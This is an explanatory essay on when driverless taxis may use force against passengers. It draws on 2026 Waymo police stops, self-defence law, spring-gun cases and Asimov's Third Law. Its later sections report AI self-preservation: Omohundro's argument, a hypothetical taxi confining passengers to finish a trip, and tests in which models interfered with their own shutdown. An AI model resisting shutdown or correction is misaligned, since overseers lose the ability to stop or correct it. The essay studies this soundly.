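# Autonomous vehicles that use force against passengers: why "self-defence" rules for machines are hard to specify

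## What counts as force by a vehicle, and when is force self-defence?

An autonomous vehicle is a car driven by software instead of a person. Several companies run such cars as taxis, including Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. The passenger picks a destination on a phone, and the software and the company control nearly everything else, including the speed, the route, the doors, and whether the car moves at all. A machine uses force when it physically compels, confines, hurts or incapacitates a person, and a driverless taxi can at least compel and confine people with its existing equipment. Courts and legislatures have developed rules over centuries for when one person may use force on another, and self-defence is the most familiar of them. Nobody has settled what the equivalent would be for a machine. Two police stops in California in 2026 provide some facts to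 start from.

On the afternoon of 6 July, a Waymo employee told police in San Mateo, south of San Francisco, that two passengers were shooting out of one of the company's cars and seemed drunk, according to Phan's *Waymo calls San Mateo police on teens for drinking, shooting toy guns* (2026). Staff had been watching through the cabin camera. KTVU's *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (2026) reports that they described a black firearm that the passengers raised and lowered, handed to each other and hid from pedestrians, and that they saw it recoil. An operator told the passengers that the car had a fault, and it stopped in a shopping-centre car park, where police surrounded it. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo reports teen riders for bad behavior* (2026) describes a police video in which a dog and at least five officers with raised weapons approach the car.

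The passengers were 15-year-old boys, and their gun was a toy that fires Orbeez, small beads that swell and soften in water. 404 Media's *Cops Say Waymo Snitched on Teens for Allegedly Drinking* reports that the toy had been painted over. Officers also found an open container of alcohol. The boys cooperated, nobody was hurt, and they went home with their parents while the district attorney considered charges.

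People did most of this. A person watched the live video, took the toy for a gun, called the police, kept them updated and told the boys the story about the fault, which the police spokesperson, Jeanine Luna, called a "ruse". It is less clear whether a person or software first noticed the boys' behaviour. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (NPR, 2026) reports that, according to police, Waymo's systems had detected behaviour that set off a safety response, but Luna told Phan she was not sure what had alerted the staff. Waymo did not answer when the Associated Press asked.

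Ding (2026), in the Associated Press account *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo*, says the company "remotely" forced the car into the car park, which sounds as if someone steered it from a desk. Waymo says its staff cannot do that. *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz, relays the company's explanation that remote operators (employees who can watch, speak to or redirect a car from a distance) supply context and suggestions, while the software controls the driving throughout. Most likely, a person decided the car should stop there and the software determined how. Remote operators can still make mistakes. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus, then drove past it after a remote operator gave it incorrect information.

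HOT 105's *Waymo car delivers misbehaving teens to California police*, citing a local television station, says that Waymo locked the doors remotely. The police deny it. "The occupants were not locked in and had every ability to exit the vehicle," Luna wrote to Ding, and she told NPR much the same. The police are not neutral about their own operation, and Waymo has not commented. But the police account is the only one from anyone who was there, and the report of the lock is second-hand, so it is safer to assume the doors were unlocked. The boys probably stayed in their seats because of the lie, which is how Stumpf reads the police statement in *Don't Get Too Rowdy In A Waymo, Kids*. That reading is plausible because a passenger who thinks the car has broken down waits for somebody to fix it.

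A case two months later involved a real gun. Shortly before 4 a.m. on 3 September, Waymo pulled over one of its cars carrying a boy and a girl in San Francisco's Richmond District and alerted the emergency services. Its spokesperson cited a "violation of our terms of service involving a firearm", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pulls over, calls cops on juvenile riders who had ‘ghost gun’*. Police found a loaded AR-style ghost gun (a privately assembled rifle with no serial number), mace spray and suspected marijuana in the car. Both passengers went to a juvenile hall, and *Pair of Juveniles Arrested After Waymo Reports 'AR-Style' Ghost Gun to SFPD* (Ruskin, 2026) reports charges of illegal possession. Here too it is unclear who or what saw the weapon. Tom's Hardware's *Waymo robotaxi calls cops on riders handling loaded AR-style ghost gun* suggests that sensors flag something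 and a human then reviews the footage, but presents this only as its understanding of the procedure.

The San Mateo stop looked more like an attack than the San Francisco stop, but it was less dangerous. The staff in San Mateo believed they were watching a shooting in progress, but there was no gun. In San Francisco there was a loaded rifle, though no one is reported to have fired it or pointed it at a person. The law of self-defence has to deal with both kinds of scene, and its conditions point to different answers here.

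### From a warning to an injury

What Waymo did in July sits somewhere in the middle of a range of things a vehicle or its operator could do to a passenger. Ordered roughly from mildest to gravest, the range looks like this:

| Response | What happens | What the passenger can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | A voice in the cabin tells the passenger to stop | Comply, argue or ignore it |
| Deceive | The operator gives a false account of what the car is doing | Choose, but on false facts |
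| Immobilise | The car stops and does not drive on | Get out, if the doors open and the place is safe |
| Divert to police | The car carries the passenger to a place where officers are or soon will be | Very little until it stops |
| Confine | The doors stay shut against a passenger who wants to leave | Move about inside, phone for help |
| Restrain | A device holds the passenger's body, such as a belt that does not release | Speak |
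| Incapacitate | A stun device or a spray disables the passenger | Nothing, while the effect lasts |
| Injure | The machine wounds or kills | Depends on the wound |

Warnings and deception are forms of persuasion, because the passenger still decides what happens next, even if deception has tampered with the decision. Force begins when the car stops and does not drive on, because the passenger's agreement no longer affects where the car goes. When a taxi driver pulls up at a well-lit kerb and tells a customer to get out, the driver has refused a service, and most people would hesitate to call that force. The same stop on the shoulder of a motorway at night leaves the passenger with open doors and nowhere to go. The severity of immobilisation therefore varies widely, and a rule should not treat "stop the car" as one action with one level of harm.

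The order in the table is also rough because how an action is carried out can move it up several places. Every stop involves a car's mass and speed, which are the most dangerous things about it. Ding describes a bystander's photographs of the San Mateo boys hanging out of the windows. If the car had braked hard then, the mild response of immobilising would have become injuring, without anybody choosing that.

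Deception, unlike the other items in the list, uses no force, but here it kept the passengers in the car as a lock would have. There is a decent argument for it in this case. People who believed they were dealing with an armed and drunken passenger had reason not to announce that the police were coming, and two calm boys in a parked car were probably safer than two boys climbing out with a black-painted gun just as officers arrived. The argument against it is that it removes the passenger's chance to put things right. If the boys had been told to drop the gun, they might have said that it was a toy. None of the reports mentions a warning before the ruse, and Waymo did not answer Ding's question about whether anybody told the boys that the car was pulling over. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, talking to NPR, compared the cabin camera to a taxi driver's glance in the mirror, but in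 his example somebody then tells the passengers to stop, which seems not to have happened in San Mateo.

Diverting a passenger to the police can put the passenger in danger even if the vehicle itself hurts nobody. The officers who meet the car can use force, and their belief about what is inside comes from the company. In San Mateo, officers had heard that a firearm was being shot from a moving vehicle, and they carried out what police call a high-risk stop, with weapons drawn and a dog. The danger to the boys came from officers acting on a mistake that had started with a camera. Any estimate of how harmful the response was has to include what armed officers might have done on that information.

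The company also decides whether to act at all. A few days before the San Mateo stop, the Los Angeles Times reported that a Santa Monica resident had seen three boys sitting on the open window ledges of a moving Waymo. Somebody told the company, and the car kept going. In June, as Ding recounts, a burglar stole clothes from a San Francisco yoga studio and left in a Waymo. Nobody has published the rule, if there is one, that separates these rides from the ones that ended in a car park, so passengers have good reason to wonder what triggers a police intervention. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, told NPR that they may now be wondering this.

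### What a person has to show

A person who claims self-defence must meet several conditions at once. The details differ between countries and between American states, but the core conditions are much the same. The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have drawn on, covers most of them by permitting force that a person believes is immediately necessary to protect against someone else's unlawful force on the present occasion.

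Self-defence requires an unlawful threat. A shopper may push off a stranger who grabs him in a supermarket aisle, but a shoplifter may not push off a police officer who grabs him there during a lawful arrest. A camera would record nearly the same scene in both cases, but not whether the person grabbing had the right to do so, which determines whether pushing back is allowed.

"Unlawful" is also wider than "blameworthy". Under the Model Penal Code, an attack is still unlawful if the attacker has a defence such as youth or mental incapacity, so a person hit by a delirious man may use force in self-defence. The delirious man is legally an aggressor, meaning a person whose unlawful conduct creates the threat. Moral philosophers disagree about whether killing such an attacker is permissible. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1991 that a person may kill a wholly innocent attacker in self-defence,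 and Michael Otsuka replied in 1994 that this is no better than killing a bystander. The dispute would matter a good deal in a taxi fleet, because some passengers who thrash about and strike their companions will be having a seizure or a psychotic episode.

Imminence means that the attack is under way or about to happen. If a neighbour threatens on Thursday to attack you on Saturday, you may call the police, but you may not attack him on Friday. The condition can be harsh. In 1989 the Supreme Court of North Carolina refused to let a jury consider self-defence for Judy Norman, who had shot her husband while he slept after years of severe abuse, because a sleeping man was not about to attack. Critics of the ruling say imminence is only a proxy for necessity, and that a person with no other way out should not have to wait until an attack is imminent. Suppose that a vehicle's passenger says on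 the phone that he will stab somebody when he arrives. The attack is not imminent, but the car is taking him to it. Refusing to drive on seems plainly right, and it probably needs no theory of self-defence, since a carrier can often decline to carry. Locking him in until the police come would need a justification, either self-defence, which would have to meet the imminence condition, or some other legal authority.

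Force is necessary only if nothing less harmful would have stopped the attack. If a drunken guest at a party swings a fist at you and you can step into the kitchen and shut the door, breaking his jaw is not necessary. In theory, a machine should do well on this condition, because designers can list its options in advance and rank them. But a vehicle's options are unusual. It cannot step between two passengers or hold somebody's wrist. It can stop, open the doors, sound the horn, or put a human voice in the cabin. If one passenger is choking another, none of these is sure to work, and the next option a designer could add may be far more violent than what a human bystander would try.

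Force used in self-defence must be proportionate as well as necessary, which means comparing the harm it does with the harm it prevents. If a much larger person unlawfully slaps you across the face, you may not use a kitchen knife on him, even if nothing else would stop a second slap. American law firmly limits deadly force to threats of death, serious bodily injury or a short list of grave crimes such as kidnapping. The comparison is looser for lesser force, and a person may, within reason, hurt an attacker more than the attacker would have hurt him.

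Self-defence also depends on what the defender believed was happening. A woman walking home at dusk sees a man running at her with something long and metallic in his hand, and she hits him with her bag. Even if he was a neighbour returning her umbrella, she acted in self-defence, because she reasonably believed he was attacking her. American courts mostly require the belief to be both honest and reasonable. In the best-known case, Bernhard Goetz shot four young men on a New York subway train in December 1984 after one of them asked him for five dollars. The state's highest court held in 1986 that his feeling of danger was not enough, and that a reasonable person also had to be able to hold the same belief. English law accepts an honest belief even if it was unreasonable, but the force must be reasonable on the facts as the defender believed them to be.

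Some places add a duty to retreat. In New York, a man whom a stranger threatens outside a bar must leave instead of using deadly force if he knows he can do so in complete safety. He has no such duty in his own home. California imposes no duty to retreat, and in England a jury weighs the chance to get away as one factor among others. A driverless car can readily drive away from people outside it, but not from a passenger. The closest equivalent is to stop and open the doors so that whoever is in danger can leave.

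Nearly the same conditions govern force used to defend someone else, which is the form that matters most for a vehicle, because it is doubtful that the law would let a machine defend itself, but it certainly lets passengers and pedestrians be defended. Someone who steps in to defend another person often hasn't seen how the conflict began. In a 1962 New York case, a man named Young saw two older men struggling with an 18-year-old in the street and went to the boy's rescue. The men were plain-clothes detectives making a lawful arrest. The court upheld Young's conviction for assault on the principle that a rescuer has no more right to use force than the person he rescues. Most American jurisdictions now protect a rescuer who makes a reasonable mistake, but the older principle has the merit of putting the risk of misreading a scene on the person who chose to intervene. That risk is a recurring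 one for a fleet operator, which intervenes many times, as a matter of policy, in scenes it sees through a camera.

The two California stops meet these conditions to different degrees. If the facts were as the San Mateo staff believed, nearly all the conditions were met: an unlawful threat to people in the street was already under way, and the response was near the mild end of the table. It is debatable whether their belief was reasonable, but the recoil and the black paint are strong evidence that it was, and Luna told KTVU that toys painted this way fool the untrained eye. The case for self-defence is weaker in San Francisco because, on what has come out so far, the staff knew of a gun but not of any attack, so there was nothing for defensive force to stop. Waymo's spokesperson pointed to its terms of service and did not claim that the company had been protecting anyone from an assault,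 which is consistent with this reading. A company can probably justify a warning, an immobilisation and a call to the police on the ground that it owns the car and the customer broke the contract. That justification starts to fail somewhere around confinement, where the law on holding people against their will applies, and it fails entirely for a machine that stuns.

### Justification and excuse

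Lawyers distinguish two ways in which a person who did something normally criminal can escape punishment. A justified act was permissible, all things considered, as when a woman shoves a mugger away. An excused act was wrong, but the person is not to blame because of the condition they were in, as when a bank clerk hands over the contents of the safe because somebody is holding her child at gunpoint, or a man in a psychotic state attacks a postman he takes for a demon.

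Nobody may lawfully fight back against justified force, and others may help to apply it. Excused force is still wrongful, so its target may resist. Theorists have disagreed for decades about which category covers the woman who hit her umbrella-carrying neighbour in mistaken self-defence. George Fletcher, in *Rethinking Criminal Law* (1978), held that mistaken self-defence can only be an excuse, because the neighbour had done nothing to lose his right not to be hit. The Model Penal Code treats her force as justified. Kent Greenawalt, writing in 1984, thought the line between the two categories was too blurred for the law to rely on it much.

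The border between justification and excuse matters more for a machine than Greenawalt's scepticism suggests. Excuses exist because human beings are frail in ways the rest of us recognise. Oliver Wendell Holmes put this in its classic form in the US Supreme Court in 1921: "Detached reflection cannot be demanded in the presence of an uplifted knife." A program that controls a car feels no fear. Engineers chose its responses in an office months earlier, with time for detached reflection, so a court would have no terror or confusion to forgive. A designer also cannot sensibly write an instruction to use force whenever the force would be excusable, so the instruction has to rest on a justification. On Fletcher's view, a justification requires the attack to be real. On the Code's view, a reasonable belief is enough, but somebody must then say whose belief it is when no employee was watching. It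 could be the engineer's general confidence in the detector or a score that the software computed at the time, though neither is much like what the law has meant by "belief".

Fletcher's version has the uncomfortable result that if a machine had sprayed the San Mateo boys in the face because of a toy gun, they would have been entitled to smash the machine.

### When the person harmed is no aggressor

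The cases so far involve force against an attacker, or someone who looked like one. A different defence, called necessity, covers harm to people who have done nothing. The Model Penal Code's term, "choice of evils", is clearer, because "necessity" is also the name of one of the conditions of self-defence. For example, hikers caught in a blizzard may break into an empty cabin and eat the food, even though the owner has threatened nobody, because freezing to death would be much worse than the damage.

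A choice of evils is stricter than self-defence because the harm avoided must be greater than the harm done. In self-defence, a person whom three men are trying to kill may kill all three, even though more lives are lost than saved, because the attackers have lost a protection that the cabin owner still has. Many legal systems don't allow a choice-of-evils defence at all for killing an innocent person. In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, of murder for killing and eating a cabin boy who was already near death. The court held that they had no defence even though they would probably have died otherwise, but the Crown commuted their death sentences to six months in prison.

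When a car moves or stops, it affects everyone inside. Suppose that one boy in the San Mateo car had been shooting and the other pleading with him to stop. Immobilising the car and delivering it to armed officers would have been defence of others against the shooter. It would also have harmed his innocent friend, which only a choice of evils could justify. So pressing one button can require a different justification for each passenger, and each justification weighs the harms differently. This may be the clearest way in which the human rules do not fit a vehicle, because a human guard can usually take hold of one person and a vehicle mostly cannot.

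Public discussion of ethics in driverless cars has mostly been about crashes in which the car must hit either one person or five. The puzzle derives from the runaway tram in a 1967 essay by Philippa Foot. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues reported on the Moral Machine, a website that had collected almost 40 million answers to such questions from around the world. These dilemmas concern a choice of evils rather than self-defence, because nobody is attacking anyone. The car itself is the source of the danger, every outcome hurts somebody innocent, and the decision is how to divide the harm. That decision depends on physical facts such as speed, distance and the number of people, which a car's sensors measure fairly well.

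When a passenger may be an attacker, the car can usually avoid harming anyone itself by doing nothing. The decisive facts are what people are doing and what they have a right to do, so solving the tram puzzle doesn't help determine whether the black object on the back seat is a gun. A crash is also over in a second or two, before any human could give an instruction, whereas in San Mateo the staff had time to watch, telephone the police, talk to the boys and choose a car park.

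## May a machine defend itself or its owner's property?

In law, a car cannot be the victim of an assault. When a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed an empty Waymo and set it on fire in February 2024, the victim was the company that owned it, and the crime was damage to property. Even if a machine that used force against such a crowd appeared to be defending itself, the legal question would be whether an absent owner may protect his property with a device that hurts people. Courts have dealt with that question since the early nineteenth century, because landowners used to set spring guns, firearms rigged to go off when somebody trips a wire or opens a door.

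### Spring guns in court

An Englishman named Holbrook grew expensive tulips in a walled garden about a mile from his house. After thieves took flowers and roots worth more than £20, he set a spring gun there, with wires about fifteen inches off the ground across several paths, and put up no notice. A young man named Bird went in to fetch a stray peafowl and set off the gun. Quimbee's *Bird v. Holbrook*, a summary for law students, gives Bird's age as 19 and says the shot wounded him severely above the knee.

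Bird sued and won in 1828. *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices* (Bohlen and Burns, 1926) reports that Chief Justice Best put most weight on the missing notice, because an owner who hides a gun seems to want to injure trespassers rather than deter them. Burrough, another judge in *Bird v Holbrook*, reasoned more broadly that Holbrook could not lawfully even have detained Bird if Holbrook had been there in person, and that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly".

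Notice mattered to Best because of a case eight years earlier, in which a court had rejected the claim of a wounded trespasser who knew there were spring guns in the wood. That ruling caused a public outcry, and in 1827 Parliament made it a crime to set a spring gun with intent to do grievous harm, except inside a dwelling house at night. Bohlen and Burns thought the ruling was wrong in principle, because a landowner who announces that he will shoot trespassers gains no right to shoot them, and a person who takes a risk has not agreed to be hurt. The same reasoning would apply to a robotaxi. If a company announced on a cabin sticker or in its terms of service that the car may stun anyone who damages it, the stunning would be no more lawful.

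The best-known American case began in an empty Iowa farmhouse that Bertha Briney had inherited. For ten years people broke in, smashed windows and took household items. She and her husband Edward boarded up the windows and put up no-trespassing signs. In June 1967 they fixed a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom doorknob. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to the legs at Bertha's suggestion. Five weeks later Marvin Katko, who thought the house was abandoned, came in looking for old bottles and fruit jars. When he opened the bedroom door, the gun fired and blew away much of his lower leg.

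A jury awarded Katko $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the award, even though Katko had pleaded guilty to theft. The court held that an owner may use reasonable force to protect property, but not force that is likely to kill or seriously injure unless the trespasser is committing a violent felony or endangering somebody's life. It reasoned that human life and limb are worth more than possessions, to society as well as to the person hurt. One judge, Larson, dissented. He thought the jury should have had to decide whether the Brineys only wanted to frighten intruders, as both had said.

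When the Brineys lowered the barrel of their spring gun in June, they set one level of force for everyone who might later open that door, including a child or a police officer. An engineer who fixes the strength of a car's response at the factory is in much the same position.

Iowa has since made the law stricter. Under *Spring guns and traps* in the Iowa Code (2017), it is a crime to set a trap that is meant for people and can seriously injure them, wherever the trap is and whether or not it goes off. In *Landmarks*, Meyerowitz (2019) asked what the Brineys' shotgun case means for security robots. A California case decided three years after the Iowa ruling is more useful for that question, because the judges explained what is wrong with letting a device decide whether to use force.

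Don Ceballos lived alone above his garage in San Anselmo, north of San Francisco. In March 1970 someone stole tools from his home, and on 12 May he found pry marks on the garage door. The next day he mounted a loaded pistol inside, aimed it at the middle of the doors and wired it to fire if either opened a few inches. On 15 May, while he was out, two unarmed boys aged 16 and 15 came to the house. The older boy, Stephen, removed the lock with a crowbar and pulled the door open, and the bullet hit him in the face. He survived and testified that he had gone for musical equipment to sell to pay a debt, though he was not sure he would have stolen it.

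In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), the Supreme Court of California unanimously upheld a jury's conviction of Ceballos for assault with a deadly weapon. Ceballos had argued that he could lawfully have shot a burglar if he had been there, so he could lawfully set a pistol to fire in his absence. The court held that he could not have lawfully shot the boys even in person, because deadly force against a burglar requires a threat of death or serious injury, and nobody else was there to be threatened. The judges also objected to the trap itself, because a person who is present may realise that deadly force is unnecessary, while deadly mechanical devices are "without mercy or discretion" and endanger children, firefighters and police officers as well as thieves.

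### What an absent owner may leave behind

Many American courts had already accepted Ceballos's argument that a device may do whatever its owner could lawfully have done if present. The principle appears in section 85 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the law on civil injuries. But under section 85 the owner of a deadly device escapes liability only if the intruder really was dangerous, not if he merely appeared to be. Suppose a woman hears a man break open her back door at night and shoots him, and he turns out to be a drunken neighbour who has come to the wrong house. She may well have a defence, because she reasonably believed that he was a dangerous burglar. If she had been asleep upstairs and a spring gun wired to the door had shot him instead, she would be liable.

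The neighbour behaved the same way both times, but Bohlen and Burns found an explanation for the difference in a South Carolina case from 1921. Requiring a defender to honestly believe the danger is real protects harmless people, because someone who is present may realise that appearances are misleading, for example by recognising the neighbour's voice. A spring gun removes that chance, so its owner must bear the risk that the appearances were wrong.

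The Supreme Court of California refused to use the Restatement's rule in criminal cases, whatever its merits in civil ones. It objected that people cannot follow a rule that makes their guilt depend on luck, an argument it took from a draft commentary on the Model Penal Code. On 13 May Ceballos could not know who would open his garage. Under the rule, he would have been innocent if the pistol had hit a murderer and guilty if it had hit a firefighter, although he had done the same thing.

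Under the Code itself, whether a person may use a device to protect property does not depend on who sets it off. The device must not be designed to cause death or serious injury, and the person must not know that it carries a substantial risk of either. Using it must also be reasonable in the circumstances. If the device is not of a customary kind, the owner must take reasonable care to let likely intruders know about it. A hidden gun fails this test even if the only person it hits is a murderer. For a stun device on an empty taxi, it would be hard to settle whether the device is too dangerous, and a warning would also be needed because taxis do not customarily have such devices. The same conditions would apply to patented anti-theft systems designed to trap or hurt car thieves.

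The law has always been more lenient toward milder devices. A landowner may put broken glass on his wall, even though he may not cut a harmless trespasser's hands himself. Bohlen and Burns considered this a sensible exception because the injury is slight, people know that such walls exist, and nobody can patrol a long boundary in person. They also cite an English case of 1857 in which a tripwire set off a loud explosion that knocked a man down and slightly injured his face and eyes. He could not recover under the law against spring guns because it covered only devices likely to kill or cause grievous harm. A car that flashes its lights and sounds its horn at a vandal falls well within this exception. Pepper spray is harder to classify because it seldom does lasting damage but causes much more pain than a fence.

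### A trap that can look before it fires

A robot with cameras and a loudspeaker is less crude than a spring gun, which is a gun fired by a tripwire. Bohlen and Burns objected that a spring gun cannot tell a guest from a thief, give a warning or choose how much force to use. A legal text, *§ 20.04 Spring Guns*, makes nearly the same objection and adds that a trap cannot find out whether a warning would have been enough. A robot could tell a man with a crowbar to step back, wait ten seconds and check whether he has done so. This alone is a large improvement, since an owner who is present generally has to warn an intruder before using force.

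Telling people apart is harder, because people acting lawfully often do the same things as people acting unlawfully. In January 2023 San Francisco firefighters smashed the front window of a driverless Cruise taxi to stop it from driving over their hoses. A camera might recognise a firefighter by the helmet, but it would have more trouble with a passer-by who breaks a window to reach a passenger having a heart attack, or with a police officer in plain clothes. Spring guns could not distinguish between people either, and in a Virginia case from 1923 one killed a policeman who was trying the door of a shop.

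The California judges' main complaint was that a device cannot change course when force turns out to be unnecessary. Software can in one sense, because it can check the scene many times a second and stop as soon as the man drops the crowbar, which many frightened householders would fail to do. But checking again helps only if it brings new information. A program that has mistaken a painted toy for a rifle will probably repeat the mistake when it looks at the same object through the same camera. In San Mateo, more watching did not help Waymo's staff. Questioning the boys might have helped, as might bringing in a second person who had not already heard the word "shooting". Designers who want a machine with something like the discretion the judges had in mind should probably build in similar ways to get new information or a fresh judgement.

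Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistakes. If one car mistakes a toy for a weapon, the rest of the fleet is likely to do so too, so having more cars hardly improves the chance that one will recognise the toy in time. Householders' errors vary more, and among a thousand who misjudge an intruder, some will notice the mistake in time.

Mercy is also different from accuracy. A householder who could lawfully shoot a burglar may still decide not to, perhaps because the burglar is very young and crying. A machine will hold back only for reasons that its designers listed or that it learned in training. An engineer could add crying to the list, but mercy is valuable partly because people find reasons for it that nobody anticipated.

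Good sensors therefore weaken the objection to devices without removing it, but they can change the result only when a person is in danger. Ceballos lost partly because nobody was at home, and there is nobody in an unoccupied taxi either. Even a machine with perfect judgement would not be allowed to seriously hurt anyone to save its own windows.

In those cases, much depends on whether the law treats the software as a device or more like an employee. Bohlen and Burns note that an owner is not liable when his guard honestly mistakes a visitor for a burglar, but is liable when his spring gun shoots the same visitor. A company might claim the guard's treatment for its software, especially if it could show that the software made fewer mistakes than guards do. That claim is weak at present, because the guard's protection depends on what he actually believed, and he can go to prison if he lied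 about it. If software counts as a device, the company must compensate every innocent person the software hurts, however understandable the mistake. That seems fair, since the company chose to automate force, and it gives the company a reason to be careful.

The argument for allowing a car to use force is better when there are people in it. Bohlen and Burns thought that someone who sets a trap to protect the sleeping occupants of a house could be compared to someone who fires carefully at a murderer and hits a bystander. On that view, the owner would not always be liable for injuring an innocent person whose presence nobody could have expected. They admitted that no court had adopted this idea. It would also be difficult to apply to a taxi, because innocent people can be expected in and around it all day.

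### Asimov's Third Law

Many people's picture of a robot that protects itself comes from fiction. Isaac Asimov set out his Three Laws of Robotics in the 1942 story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second makes it obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third makes it protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. The Third Law is a self-preservation rule, meaning an instruction or learned tendency that makes a machine protect its own working or existence. It gives a robot no right to fight back against a person, because the First Law forbids a robot to hit a man who comes at it with a hammer, though it may run away.

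"Runaround" describes a robot that gets stuck because two of the Laws balance each other. Two engineers on Mercury send the robot, Speedy, to fetch selenium, which they need to repair the equipment that keeps them alive. One of them gives the order casually, so the Second Law has only a weak effect. Speedy was expensive, so its makers have strengthened the Third Law. Gases near the selenium pool would destroy the robot. As Speedy approaches, the danger grows until the Third Law balances the Second, and the robot circles the pool for hours, babbling, unable to go in or come back.

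As Asimov worded them, the Laws form a strict ranking in which obeying an order always takes priority over self-preservation, so a robot that followed them would have walked to the pool and dissolved. In the story, the Laws work more like weights. Suppose the order pulls the robot, Speedy, towards the pool with a constant strength *w*, and the danger pushes him away with a strength *c*/*r*², where *r* is his distance from the pool. The two cancel at *r* = √(*c*/*w*). If the danger is four times as great, Speedy stops twice as far away. If the order is four times as strong, he stops at half the distance, but he still doesn't reach the pool. The engineers release more gas to drive him home, but he only settles at a new distance. Finally, one of them walks out into the deadly sunlight so that the First Law will outweigh everything else, and Speedy comes to save him.

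Designers of driving software often combine goals by giving each a weight, so a car could get stuck between two goals as Speedy did. Suppose a car gains points for finishing a trip and loses them for damage to itself, and a group of men surrounds it and starts kicking the doors. The car might repeatedly edge forward and back away, with a passenger inside, because the two goals balance at a certain distance from the men. A separate term for the passenger's safety would help if it were large enough. Speedy's makers strengthened the Third Law because the robot was expensive, and the owner of a taxi fleet has the same reason to give damage to the car a large weight.

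### Whether a machine can do without self-preservation

Ronald Arkin, a Georgia Tech roboticist who studies military robots, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that a robot does not need self-preservation as its foremost drive, and perhaps not at all. He sees this as an advantage. For example, if a car fails to slow down at a checkpoint, a soldier may have to shoot before finding out whether the driver is a bomber or a father with bad brakes, because waiting could kill him. A robot can wait, because if the driver is a bomber, the army loses a machine rather than a soldier.

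Arkin's argument fits an empty taxi well, since the car can let a suspicious man come up to the door and see what he wants. With a passenger inside, waiting puts the passenger at risk if the man turns out to be dangerous. Arkin also has to assume that the owner will accept the loss of the machine. Commanders and companies both dislike losing expensive machines, and either may ask the engineers to make the machine a little more protective of itself.

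A machine may also try to preserve itself without being designed to. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that self-preservation follows from almost any other goal. A system that can reason about the future will recognise that it is less likely to achieve its goal if someone switches it off or breaks it, so it has a reason to prevent this. Stuart Russell made the same point in *Human Compatible* (2019) with a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Omohundro expected this tendency in any sufficiently capable system unless its designers deliberately counteracted it.

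An autonomous taxi's goal might be to finish the trip, and a passenger might interfere by pulling an emergency handle, holding a door open or taping over a camera. Software that planned well enough, and had no other goal, might keep the doors shut to finish the trip, confining the passenger even though nobody had written a rule about force.

Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador replied to this kind of worry in 2019 that animals want to survive because they evolved, which machines did not. This is a good answer to fears of a car with a survival instinct, but Omohundro's argument requires only a goal and the ability to plan. A better reason not to worry about today's taxis is that their driving software mostly plans a few seconds ahead and probably has no information about the possibility of being switched off. General-purpose AI models do have that information, and in tests that Palisade Research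 published in 2025, several of them sometimes interfered with their own shutdown, even against explicit instructions. Researchers dispute whether the models were trying to survive or just to finish their task.

Russell's remedy is to make the machine unsure of what people want, an idea he developed with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel in "The Off-Switch Game" (2017). Suppose a car's software assigns a 60 per cent probability to driving on being good for everyone, worth +10, and a 40 per cent probability to its being bad, worth −10. Driving on is then worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the software instead lets a person decide, and she knows which case it is, she will stop the car only in the bad case. The average is then 6, so the software does best by leaving the off switch alone. In general, if *U* is the unknown value of the action, letting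 such a person decide is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than the greater of E[*U*] and 0.

That result depends on who holds the switch. In the example, if the person chooses wrongly more than 40 per cent of the time, the software does better by ignoring her. A passenger holding a knife to another passenger's throat will choose wrongly on purpose. Designers therefore have to decide whose stop commands the car should obey, because a car that obeys everybody will sometimes obey the attacker.

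### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules on self-preservation for their general-purpose models, though neither company wrote them with cars in mind. The late-2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, bars a model from adopting self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals of its own. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows Claude to voice disagreement with a decision to retrain it or shut it down, but not to resist through deception, sabotage or escape. Anthropic reasons that imperfect training could give a model bad values without anyone noticing, so people must be able to correct it.

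The difference in wording could matter. OpenAI's rule is about a model's goals, so it is less clear how it applies to Omohundro's case, in which a model protects itself only to finish a job that a user gave it. Anthropic's rule is about what the model does, whatever the reason. A rule about conduct seems safer for a vehicle, because an investigator can check from the logs whether the car kept its doors shut after an authorised command to open them, but would find it much harder to check why.

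### When the machine is worth protecting

A car needs some rule for protecting itself. Without one, it would drive through deep potholes and into floods, and its passengers would suffer. An attack on a vehicle can also be an attack on the people in it. If someone had been sitting in the Chinatown Waymo, setting it on fire would have been attempted murder or close to it, and using force to stop the attack would have been defence of others. A passenger who wrenches the steering wheel at motorway speed endangers everyone nearby, whereas smashing the dashboard of a parked car only damages property.

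A car could treat damage to itself as important only to the extent that it threatens a person. A slashed tyre on an empty, parked car would justify a call to the police and perhaps a siren. On a moving car, it would justify slowing down and stopping somewhere safe. The rule would not always be easy to apply. A man who covers a roof sensor at a red light may be playing a prank, but he may also have stopped the car from detecting a cyclist. The obvious response is for the car to stay where it is until the sensor is clear, which is safe unless someone outside is waiting to attack the passengers.

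Some philosophers would object that this treats the machine purely as equipment, when future machines might be more than that. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued in 2020 that an AI that deserves the same moral consideration as a human should be given a sense of its own worth, and that it would be wrong to design it to give up its life cheerfully for trivial reasons. Arkin's robot is so useful because it is designed to accept destruction, but on their view that design would be an injustice to a robot that could be wronged. Anthropic says in its constitution that it is uncertain whether Claude has any moral status. Few people think that the software in today's taxis has interests of its own.

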